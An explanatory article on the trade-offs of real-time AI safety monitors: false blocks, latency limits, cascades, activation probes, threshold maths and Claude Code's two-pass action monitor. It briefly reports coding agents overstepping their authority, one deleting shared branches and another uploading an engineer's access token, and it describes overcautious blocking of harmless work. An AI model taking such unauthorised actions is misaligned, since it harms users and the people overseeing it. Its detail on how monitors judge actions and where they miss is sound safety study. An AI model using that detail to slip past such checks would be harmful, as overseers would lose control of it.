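# The cost of overcautious refusals in real-time AI safety checks

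## What a real-time safety check is and how it can be too cautious

A real-time safety check is an automatic test that determines whether an AI system or a machine may take its next action. It must finish before the answer appears, the command runs or the robot's arm moves. Chatbots, coding agents, social media platforms, factory robots and cars all contain such checks. The checks have little time and often little information, so they stop harmless actions along with dangerous ones. A check is too cautious when the losses from its extra strictness outweigh the harm that strictness prevents.

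For example, suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer, to clean up after a test. The test has left behind a folder of temporary files, and the project's configuration stores the folder's location in a variable called BUILD_DIR. Claude Code proposes the shell command `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"`, which deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The folder holds only files nobody needs, so deleting it would do no harm.

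Before the command runs, a second AI model receives the programmer's messages and the agent's commands and returns a verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has read, because a hostile file could contain text that sways the verdict. The second model therefore can't tell whether BUILD_DIR points to the junk folder or to the only copy of a year's work. Anthropic lists deletions of this kind among the actions the model blocks by default. The model lifts the block if the agent writes out the full path in place of the variable, or if the programmer names the folder. Here the block was a mistake, and the agent deletes the folder after one retry with the full path.

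The second model is a *monitor*, an automatic check that can block, stop or redirect what an AI system or machine is about to do. It is also an *inline check*, because the command waits for its result rather than being reviewed after it has run. Its *latency budget* is how long it can take before the delay becomes unacceptable or dangerous. Stopping the harmless deletion was a *false block*, or false positive in statistics. Letting the command through would have been a *miss*, or false negative, if the variable had pointed to the year's work.

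The block was false because the command was harmless, but it was reasonable for a monitor that could not tell where the variable pointed. Other false blocks are harder to justify. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a design for screening users' requests before a chatbot begins to answer, gives the example of someone asking whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of the criminal law. This is a legal question, but a crude monitor may block it because it contains alarming words.

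Many monitors compute a risk score and block everything that scores above a set value, the *threshold*. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor stricter, so it misses fewer harmful things but blocks more harmless ones. Claude Code's monitor has no threshold to adjust in its first, fast pass, which outputs only yes or no. Instead, Anthropic makes this pass strict by instructing it to "err on the side of blocking". A slower second pass then re-examines whatever the first one flags.

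Some false blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters meant to stop people from using Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, for cyberattacks. Anthropic set these filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

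Whether a block counts as false also depends on what the operator wants the system to do. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that the ride-hailing company Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. Operators can configure it to block questions outside an agent's job, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice. The researchers score such a block as correct even when the question is innocent, though the customer may consider it a mistake. Error counts from two operators with different rules therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

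Latency budgets for text are short. Uber's engineers set theirs below 100 milliseconds and ruled out models hosted by outside companies because network delays kept pushing checks past that limit. *COGNIT-Guard* puts the typical budget below 50 milliseconds. Users of coding agents can tolerate longer delays, since the agent may work for minutes or hours anyway, but each check still adds a round trip to a server before the command runs.

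Designers must also choose what happens when no verdict arrives. Anthropic has Claude Code deny the action, for instance when the check on its server times out. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar monitor in the coding agent Codex, separates timeouts from denials, and Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. If a timeout stops a harmless command, the command is falsely blocked without any assessment of its risk.

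### Refusals by the model and blocks by a monitor

A chatbot can also refuse a request without any monitor, because developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. The model writes this kind of refusal as an ordinary answer, which may include an explanation or partial help. A monitor works from outside the model, and its block takes effect whatever the model would have written.

An overcautious model and an overcautious monitor need different fixes. A developer can loosen a monitor by moving its threshold or rewriting its rules, without changing the model. Making the model itself less cautious usually requires more training. Trained refusals matter to the study of monitors mainly because users often cannot tell whether the model or the monitor stopped them.

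Programmers who build on Anthropic's models can tell a monitor's block from a refusal by the model. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a monitor's block ends the response with a machine-readable code, confusingly named "refusal", while the model's own refusal arrives as normal text. The distinction is less clear to ordinary users, who Anthropic acknowledges experience the safety margin as the model declining reasonable requests.

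People who mistake a block for the model's opinion of their question usually respond by arguing or explaining themselves. That may persuade a model, but it does little against a monitor that still detects the offending passage in the conversation. Anthropic warns developers that continuing without removing or rephrasing that passage will bring further blocks. The user may not have written the passage. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories of earlier conversations. A user may therefore reword a question several times when the trigger is in an attached document.

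### The forms a block can take

The simplest form is a refusal, which leaves the user without a complete answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says a block can come before the first word or partway through, and it advises developers to discard any partial text.

Anthropic also offers a milder form, *fallback*, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model. In the company's chat application, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The user can switch back to the stronger model, but the same block may recur while the original request remains in the conversation. If the block comes before any output, fallback also delays the first word by the time spent on the failed attempt.

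Coding agents can bring in a human when a safety check blocks an action. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Codex lets the user approve a recently denied action for one retry, but OpenAI's monitor still checks the retry and can deny it again.

On a social media platform, a block keeps a post from appearing or takes it down. In a factory, it can be a protective stop, which halts a robot when a sensor detects a person too close to it. The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), distinguishes this stop from the normal stop and from the emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand. The 2011 edition required every robot to have at least one protective stop function to which external protective devices can connect, according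 to the OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes data standards for machines. In a car, the equivalent is automatic braking when sensors detect an obstacle ahead.

These forms differ in how much time the check has and what a person can correct afterwards. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Form of block | Time for the check | What a person can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by a chatbot | Tens of milliseconds per check | The user can rephrase and resend |
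| Fallback to a weaker model | The same, plus the second model's start | The user can return to the stronger model |
| Request for human approval | Up to a few seconds, then as long as the person takes | Approval lets the command run |
| Removal of a post | About a second at upload; hours or days once it is online | The platform can restore the post, but not the readers it missed |
| Protective stop of a robot | A fraction of a second | An operator can restart the machine, but the lost production time is gone |
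| Automatic braking | About a second | The driver can speed up again, but a car behind may already have had to brake |

A false block in a chat window or terminal mostly wastes time and frustrates the user, but a false block on the road physically affects the vehicle and can create a new danger.

### Which checks can wait for a later review

An operator can delay a safety check if the damage could still be repaired once the check finds it. When text appears word by word, the damage can't be undone, because a reader may already have seen a dangerous instruction. Uber's monitor therefore checks each request before the agent starts work and each response before the customer receives it. Pal and colleagues conclude that neither check can run in the background.

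Safety checks on streamed text can be scheduled in different ways. *SentGuard* (2026), a monitor that checks responses sentence by sentence, includes a simple model of the delay. If a response has N tokens (word fragments) in M sentences and the chatbot writes v tokens per second, writing it takes N/v seconds. A single check at the end that takes D seconds brings the total to N/v + D, but the reader must either wait for the whole response or read it before the verdict. Pausing after every sentence for a check of D seconds brings the total to N/v + MD. The system can also check each sentence while the chatbot writes the next one. If a check takes no longer than writing a sentence, the total is again N/v + D, and the reader sees each sentence soon after it is written.

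In the *SentGuard* measurements, the average response has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. Pausing for a check after every sentence therefore adds 576 milliseconds, while checking each sentence as the next is written adds only 36. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens per second, a sentence takes 200 milliseconds to write, so each check finishes well before the next sentence does. The monitor would fall behind only above about 280 tokens per second.

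A monitor that examines every token has much less time for each check. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares the time for one verdict with the time the chatbot needs for one token. If the verdict takes longer, either the reader sees more words before the block, or the system holds the text back and releases it at the monitor's pace. The monitor also judges text before it can see the rest of the response, and *FreoStream* (2026) gives this lack of context as the reason such monitors tend to stop sensitive but harmless text.

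Commands vary more. Anthropic's log of incidents with its own coding agents includes one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches (separate lines of work on a project), and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A later review could find the upload but could not rule out that someone had already copied the token. But Anthropic lets ordinary edits to files inside the project skip the monitor, because the programmer can inspect them afterwards using version control, software that records earlier states of the files.

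OpenAI chooses which actions to review by whether they stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex runs most commands in the sandbox without review and calls the monitor only when the agent asks to act outside it. A harmful edit inside the sandbox can still spoil the user's files. The sandbox limits how far the damage spreads, which is a weaker assurance than being able to reverse it.

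Claude Code users can turn on a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the monitor, including commands their own rules would have approved at once. Anthropic describes the setting as trading latency for coverage. That trade may suit someone who expects a rare but destructive command, but probably not someone who runs the same harmless test hundreds of times a day.

Moving machinery leaves the least choice about when to check for danger. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in a second, and a person walking towards a robot covers about 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second. An engineer can study the sensor records the next day and improve the settings, but that is too late to prevent a collision. Patterns of misuse, by contrast, may show only across many conversations, so an inline check on one request can miss them. Anthropic analyses such patterns afterwards as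 a separate defence. Online posts fall in between, because a platform can take a post down after an hour, but the harm done by then depends on how many people have seen it.

Three things show how a monitor's caution affects its use. The first is the false-block rate, the share of harmless items it blocks. The second is how users respond to blocks. Before OpenAI introduced its monitor, Codex stopped for human approval of mundane actions, and Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switched to a mode without the sandbox's restrictions or wrote rules that let whole families of commands through. The third is how the blocking threshold changes over time. It tends to rise after complaints and fall after incidents. When Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters in June 2026, Anthropic added a stricter filter that closed the gap, accepted that it would stop more harmless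 coding requests, and committed to refining it. These three things affect one another, because a stricter threshold blocks more harmless work, and users who lose patience may switch the monitor off and lose its protection.

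## Why a time limit produces false blocks

A time limit restricts how large a monitor can be, how much text it can read and how long it can work on a verdict, so the monitor separates harmful items from harmless ones less well. The operator then has to choose between more misses and more false blocks. If a miss could be disastrous, accepting more false blocks often does less harm.

### What a monitor gives up to be fast

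The simplest way to speed up a monitor is to use a smaller model, which does less computation for each verdict. *Predict, Don't React* compares versions of one streaming monitor that differ in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The version with 1 billion parameters wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless responses in a test full of alarming words, and missed 5.5% of harmful responses in another test. The version with 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged 4.5% and missed 4.9%, so it made fewer errors of both kinds, though the drop in misses was small.

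A monitor can also save time by reading less. In the *FreoStream* experiments, a small monitor that read only the user's request wrongly blocked 26.2% of harmless requests and missed 55.7% of disguised harmful ones. When the same monitor also read the chatbot's complete response, these figures fell to 17.1% and 30.3%. The rates are high because the researchers chose harmless requests that look dangerous and harmful ones written to evade detection, so they are weak evidence of how often the monitor would err on ordinary traffic. With a different monitor and chatbot, reading the response halved the misses but raised false blocks from 10.6% to 12.9%.

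*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor that reads only the current request cannot be perfectly accurate if the same request is harmless in one conversation and completes a harmful plan in another. To rule out every miss, the monitor must also refuse the harmless user. A larger model would not help, because the two requests are identical.

More time would not always supply the missing context, since Anthropic keeps file contents from Claude Code's monitor for security.

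A third way to save time is to skip step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out an argument before its verdict, because each token takes time to write. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured a reasoning monitor that wrote about 238 tokens and took about 10 seconds per verdict, while a monitor that output only a label took 68 milliseconds. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) limit the length of the reasoning and study how accuracy and latency change with that limit.

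Researchers disagree about how much this saving reduces accuracy. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests a monitor that reasons in its internal activity instead of in words. Increasing the number of internal reasoning steps from zero to six raised its F1 score, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall, from 80.9 to 83.8. It also raised latency from 236 to 342 milliseconds. A monitor that wrote out its reasoning took about 4,400 milliseconds. Even the internal-reasoning monitor with no steps would have exceeded Uber's limit of 100 milliseconds.

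Other experiments found no benefit from reasoning. The 68-millisecond monitor was more accurate on chatbot responses than the reasoning monitor it was compared with. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared versions of the same base model trained with and without written reasoning and found that they performed equally well. The paper suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, or that moderation may not need it.

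The *FreoStream* results give some support to the first explanation. On its deliberately borderline requests, a reasoning step that could overrule the fast monitor cut false blocks from 28.7% to 7.2%, while misses rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. Reasoning may matter mainly for items that look dangerous, which are also the ones a crude monitor tends to block by mistake.

### Judging a beginning without its end

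A monitor that checks a response as the chatbot writes it also doesn't have the ending yet. *FreoStream* gives the example of a response about preventing overdoses. A monitor may block it once the text reaches "how to overdose", before the part about prevention.

*Predict, Don't React* defines the score a monitor should give an unfinished response as the average harmfulness of its plausible continuations. To estimate this in training, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each, had a slower monitor score all sixteen, and took the mean. Suppose four of the sixteen are harmful and score 1, and the other twelve are harmless and score 0. The unfinished response then scores 0.25. That score is correct, but any threshold below 0.25 will block the twelve harmless continuations as well as the four harmful ones.

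Training can make false blocks more likely when the data label each conversation only as a whole. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider two conversations that begin with the same harmless text, after which one turns harmful. The shared beginning is labelled once as harmful and once as harmless, so a standard training method pushes its score towards 0.5. A high score early on is also a problem because a single flag blocks everything that follows.

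A monitor that checks one token at a time judges sentences before they are complete. *SentGuard* reports that judging fragments produces unstable verdicts and frequent false positives, especially in long reasoning, where evidence of harm builds up gradually. Whole sentences give the monitor more context.

It is hard to tell how many false blocks happen only because a monitor hasn't seen the end of a response. In the *FreoStream* tests, a streaming monitor blocked 28.4% of the harmless requests, while a monitor of the same size and family that read complete responses blocked 17.1%. But the streaming monitor was also stricter, letting through 17.2% of disguised attacks while the other let through 30.3%, so the comparison mixes the effect of strictness with the effect of seeing less of the response.

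### Overlapping scores and the trade-off curve

Signal detection theory separates these effects. Tanner and Swets's *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954) developed an early version of it to explain how people detect a faint light against an evenly lit background. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a radiologist looking for a tumour in a scan. The radiologist's answer depends on the information in the image and on a criterion, which is how suspicious the image must look before they report a tumour. A better scanner improves the information, while deciding to report every doubtful shadow changes only the criterion.

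A monitor blocks items that score above a threshold, which is its criterion. Suppose the scores of harmless items form a bell curve, and the scores of harmful items form a second curve of the same width, centred d′ standard deviations higher. The smaller d′ is, the more the curves overlap. To catch 95% of harmful items, the operator must set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the centre of the harmful curve. The false-block rate is the share of harmless items that score above this threshold, Φ(1.645 − d′), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

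| Separation d′ | False-block rate at 80% recall | At 95% recall | At 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 8.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Recall and false blocks rise together across each row as the operator moves the threshold. The classifiers improve down each column, blocking fewer harmless items at the same recall, though an operator could use part of that gain to catch more harmful items instead. If a shorter latency budget lowers d′ from 4 to 3 and the operator keeps recall at 95%, false blocks increase almost tenfold. Real scores rarely follow bell curves this neatly, so the table illustrates the mechanism and does not predict any particular monitor's error rate.

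Plotting recall against the false-block rate for every threshold gives a trade-off curve called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies it to systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. The curve starts where the system flags nothing and ends where it flags everything. Flagging at random gives a straight diagonal between these points, so a useful detector's curve must lie above it. Changing the threshold only moves a monitor to a different point on its curve, so raising the curve requires a better classifier.

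*Predict, Don't React* reports that training on the most harmful of the sixteen continuations, instead of their mean, lowered misses from 4.9% to 3.8% but raised false blocks from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training on the least harmful one raised misses to 8.6% and lowered false blocks to 4.1%. Both changes acted much like moving the threshold, whereas increasing the model from 1 to 8 billion parameters reduced both errors.

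A lower false-block rate alone does not prove that a monitor has improved. In one *FreoStream* comparison, replacing a streaming monitor of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 8 billion cut false blocks from 28.4% to 11.4%, but the share of disguised attacks that succeeded rose from 17.2% to 24.0%. Some of the drop in false blocks may have come from the larger monitor being more lenient.

### Where to put the threshold

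The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_fb the cost of a false block and C_miss the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the item is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_fb. The expected cost of letting it through is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

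(1 − p) × C_fb < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_fb / (C_fb + C_miss).

If a miss and a false block are equally bad, the monitor should block whatever is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the monitor should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, including an item that is 98% likely to be harmless.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version in which correct decisions also have costs or benefits. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses $20 by annoying the customer, approving a fraudulent one loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Compared with the right decision, a false block costs 20 + 0.02x and a miss costs 20 + x. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000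 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40 / 1,060, or about 3.8%, and a $100 payment if it is above about 15%. It should be stricter with large payments because a miss costs more, even if they are no more likely to be fraudulent.

The same reasoning applies to catastrophic misuse. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false block, the monitor should block any request whose chance of being harmful is above about one in a million. It should therefore block a request that is 99.999% likely to be harmless, because the remaining one in 100,000 chance of harm is ten times that threshold.

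Applied literally, this threshold can justify blocking almost everything. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful. If the monitor has learned nothing about a request, that request is ten times over the threshold, and it should go through only if the monitor can establish that it is at least ten times less likely than average to be harmful. A weak, fast monitor can rarely do that. The operator then needs a better monitor, must keep the service away from the public, or has set C_miss too high. C_miss should be the expected harm from letting one harmful request through. That may be far below the worst case, since many people who ask for something dangerous could not carry it out or could find the answer elsewhere.

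#### When scores are not probabilities

The formula works only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning that about one in a hundred items scored 1% is harmful. Many classifiers produce scores that rank items well but are not calibrated. Elkan describes one common type whose scores are too extreme, close to 0 or 1 for most items, although the order is usually right. He recommends choosing the threshold by testing on real data instead of using the theoretical value. That is difficult when the threshold is very low. To check whether a score of one in 10,000 is accurate, an operator would need tens of thousands of correctly labelled items with similar scores to expect even a handful of harmful ones.

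Training data cause another calibration error. Developers often train a monitor on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but harmful items are rare in real traffic. Elkan's correction converts the monitor's score to odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. It then multiplies those odds by the odds of harm in real traffic and divides by the odds of harm in the training data. The correction assumes that harmful items look the same in the training data as in real traffic, and that harmless items do too.

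Suppose a monitor is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, then used where one request in 100,000 is harmful. A request it scores at 0.99 has only about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false block, the threshold on the real probability is 0.01%, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.91. An operator who set the raw threshold to 0.0001 would block nearly every request, and would wrongly attribute this to how bad a miss is.

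### Why most blocks are false when harm is rare

When harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even an accurate monitor blocks are harmless. If 10 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a monitor with 95% recall and a false-block rate of 0.05% catches 9.5 of them on average. It also blocks 0.05% of the 999,990 harmless requests, which is about 500. Its precision is 9.5 / 509.5, or about 1.9%, so roughly 98 of every 100 blocks are mistakes.

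The 0.05% figure is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that an Anthropic monitor flagged this share of all queries over a month. That share includes correct blocks, so the monitor's false-block rate could be at most about 0.05%.

Raising recall would barely improve precision, which would still be only 2% if the monitor caught all 10 harmful requests. For half of its blocks to be correct, the original monitor would need a false-block rate of about 0.001%, about one-fiftieth of its current rate. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 10, the same monitor would have a precision of about 66%.

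Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson calculated the effect for a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in 10 records. If a detector flags all of those records and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. At one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% are. He concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system's usefulness more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

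His concern was that security officers learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. An inline check blocks automatically, with no officer involved, and the user bears the consequences. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes that operators wait before responding to alarms, since acting on every one is expensive when few users are hackers. An inline check can't wait in this way.

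A monitor with low precision can still have the right threshold. In the example, the monitor makes about 53 false blocks for each harmful request it catches, so it is better than no monitor if a miss does more harm than 53 false blocks. But that figure is an average over all blocked requests, and the threshold formula applies to the least suspicious of them, which are less likely to be harmful. An operator could therefore have good reason to run the monitor and still have set it too strictly.

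### How small error rates add up

An error rate means little unless the reader knows what counts as one item. Axelsson raises this unit-of-analysis problem for detectors, which may judge single records, groups of records or whole attacks. For AI monitors, the unit may be a token, a response, a command or a session. An error rate that is tiny per command can still affect most sessions if each session contains many commands.

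If a monitor wrongly blocks each harmless action with probability f, and the blocks are independent of one another, all n actions in a session get through with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false block is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Anthropic reports a false-block rate of 0.4% per action for Claude Code's complete two-pass monitor. Over 200 checked actions, the formula gives a 55% chance of at least one false block. The fast first pass wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. Used alone, it would interrupt the user roughly once every 12 actions, with an 83% chance of at least one false block within 20 actions.

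Assuming that false blocks are independent is a strong assumption, because actions in the same session resemble one another, and an agent whose command is blocked often tries a similar one next. A monitor that misjudges a project's folder layout once will probably misjudge it again. False blocks then cluster in fewer sessions than they would if they were independent, with more blocks in each.

Suppose the monitor makes no false blocks in 24 out of 25 sessions and wrongly blocks 10% of actions in the other. The average false-block rate is still 0.4%, but only about 4% of 200-action sessions now contain a false block, instead of 55%. Each of these sessions contains about 20 false blocks, which is the total at which Claude Code returns to manual approval.

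The assumption that blocks are independent matters even more for runs of blocks. Three false blocks in a row also trigger the return to manual approval. If blocks were independent, such a run would occur in only about one 200-action session in 80,000. In the clustered example, it would occur in about one in 150.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the monitor's block rate did not change with session length. This supports using the same f for short and long sessions, but it does not show that blocks are independent, because the average could also stay flat if blocks were clustered in a few sessions. Anthropic would have to publish how false blocks are distributed across sessions to distinguish the two. The difference matters because one interruption in every second session is a minor nuisance spread over many users, while twenty in one session would probably lead that user to turn the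 monitor off.

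## How fast checks are made more accurate

Engineers can tolerate more mistakes from a fast monitor when its decision isn't final, so they use a *cascade*, in which a fast monitor checks everything and a slower, more accurate one re-examines only what the first one flags. They also improve the fast monitor itself, often by letting it use computations that the AI model has already done. Some checks can avoid the time limit by running after the response and not blocking anything.

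### What a cascade costs and what it corrects

In a cascade, the cheap monitor first scores the item. A low score lets the item through at once. A high score sends it to the expensive monitor, which decides whether to block it. Let c1 be the cost of the cheap check, c2 the cost of the expensive one, and p the share of items that the cheap monitor escalates. The expected cost per item is

c1 + p × c2.

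Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which the first monitor uses about a third as much compute per item as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. If the second monitor uses 1 unit of compute per item, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what it would take to send everything to the second monitor. The first monitor accounts for about 77% of that total because it runs on every item, so further savings have to come mainly from reducing its compute. With these figures, the cascade would save nothing if it escalated more than two-thirds of traffic.

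The same formula gives the average delay, but the average can mislead. Suppose the fast check takes 20 milliseconds, the slower one takes a second, and the fast check escalates 5% of requests to the slower one. The average delay is 70 milliseconds, but 95% of requests wait 20 milliseconds and the rest wait 1,020. A service with a latency limit of 100 milliseconds would meet it on average but exceed it for one request in twenty.

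False blocks become rarer because both monitors must wrongly flag a harmless item before it is blocked. If the first, low-compute monitor flags 10% of harmless items and the second, high-compute monitor upholds 1% of those flags, the false-block rate is 0.1%. Misses add up, however, because either monitor can let a harmful item through. If the first monitor misses a share m of harmful items and the second releases a share h of those it receives, the cascade misses m + (1 − m) × h. The second monitor can't correct the first monitor's misses because it never receives those items. Designers therefore make the first monitor strict and accept that most of its flags will be wrong, which would be intolerable if each flag led directly to a refusal.

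### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, monitors meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what its models may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original system increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, appeared in January 2026.

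The older design used one monitor for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. The new *exchange classifier* evaluates the response together with the prompt. It checks the prompt alone first, then rechecks the conversation as each batch of new tokens arrives. It used 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model now had to process the responses.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier so that each system blocked 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older pair blocked 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier blocked 0.038%. Reading both sides of the conversation may therefore have roughly halved the number of blocks.

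The researchers then put the exchange classifier into the cascade described above, with a smaller exchange classifier in front of it. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4. A newer version of the compute-intensive monitor accounted for a factor of 3, and the cascade accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

#### How the probe works

A *probe* can do the fast check with almost no extra computation. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is a score called a logit, where zero means a 50% probability of harm and higher values mean a higher probability. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor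 with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

A probe that scores every token can produce a false block when a single token gets an unusually high score. To prevent this, the researchers average the logits over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. If one token has a logit of 8 and the other fifteen have −2, the first token alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average logit of −1.4 gives about 20%. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

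The loss function, which tells the training process how bad each error is, also had to change, because whole-conversation labels push up the scores of harmless openings. The new function weights each position t by

exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z),

where z_t is the averaged logit at that position and the sum runs over all positions. If a harmless opening scores −3 and a later harmful passage scores 3, the opening receives only 0.25% of the combined weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a conversation labelled harmless, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on any high score, so training strongly discourages the kind of spike that would cause a false block.

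Averaging and weighting each improved detection, and combining them worked best. On about 7,000 exchanges from people Anthropic asked to attack the system, the probe missed fewer attacks than the cascade's low-compute monitor and almost as few as the high-compute one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

#### The production system and its numbers

In the final system, the probe follows every response as the model writes it and escalates suspicious exchanges to an external monitor. The system then combines their logits, weighting the probe's at 55% and the external monitor's at 45%. Combining them helps because the probe and the monitor tend to make different mistakes. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the external monitor's than two external monitors' scores agreed with each other.

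Anthropic tested this system in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without affecting users. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, it would have blocked about 110 times as many queries as the full system flagged.

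| System | Computation relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Share of production queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of monitors | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The production system needs roughly 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. The evidence that it is also more secure is weaker, because the rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities respectively. If the production system had the same rate as the two-stage cascade, the 198,000 attempts on it would have uncovered 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck.

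The system that uses the least compute also blocks about 120 to 140 more queries per million than the two before it. This may be because the probe tends to flag harmless science, or because the traffic differed.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper. The newer paper's table lists the original system at 0.073%, which makes the drop only about 32%. The newer paper does not explain why the two figures differ. The 0.073% is probably the fairer baseline, since the same researchers reported it alongside the newer systems.

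### Claude Code's two-pass monitor

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. It applies a cascade of checks to an agent's actions, replacing most requests for human approval. Users had been granting 93% of those requests, and some had switched them off.

Most actions never reach the monitor, because Anthropic's auto mode first sorts them into three tiers. The first tier covers reading and searching files, along with anything the user has allowed through a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands. The second tier is edits inside the project, which also skip the monitor. The monitor checks only the third tier, which is everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. This sorting works like an extra first stage of the cascade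 that takes almost no computation.

Giving a monitor more context doesn't always make it more accurate. Anthropic withholds file contents from its monitor, and also withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve an action. When the engineers restored both, the monitor became worse at catching actions the user had not authorised. When they instead withheld the user's messages as well, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

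Both passes run the same model on the same text and differ only in the final instruction, which in the second pass tells the model to reason step by step before giving its verdict. Language models can store intermediate results for text they have already processed, so the second pass reuses nearly all the computation from the first. Most of the delay it adds comes from writing out the reasoning.

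| Test | Fast pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action pursues the user's goal by means the user did not authorise. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes, the monitor may wrongly treat the request as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the project's shared history.

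The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about 9 of the 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. But the direction of the change is clear, because the second pass can only release actions that the fast pass would have blocked. Misses also roughly tripled on the larger artificial test.

Anthropic's sample of 52 actions may bias the result because it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Each action came from a session in which an employee denied it or someone flagged it afterwards. The false-block rate was measured on many more actions, but they all came from Anthropic's employees, whose work may differ from that of other programmers.

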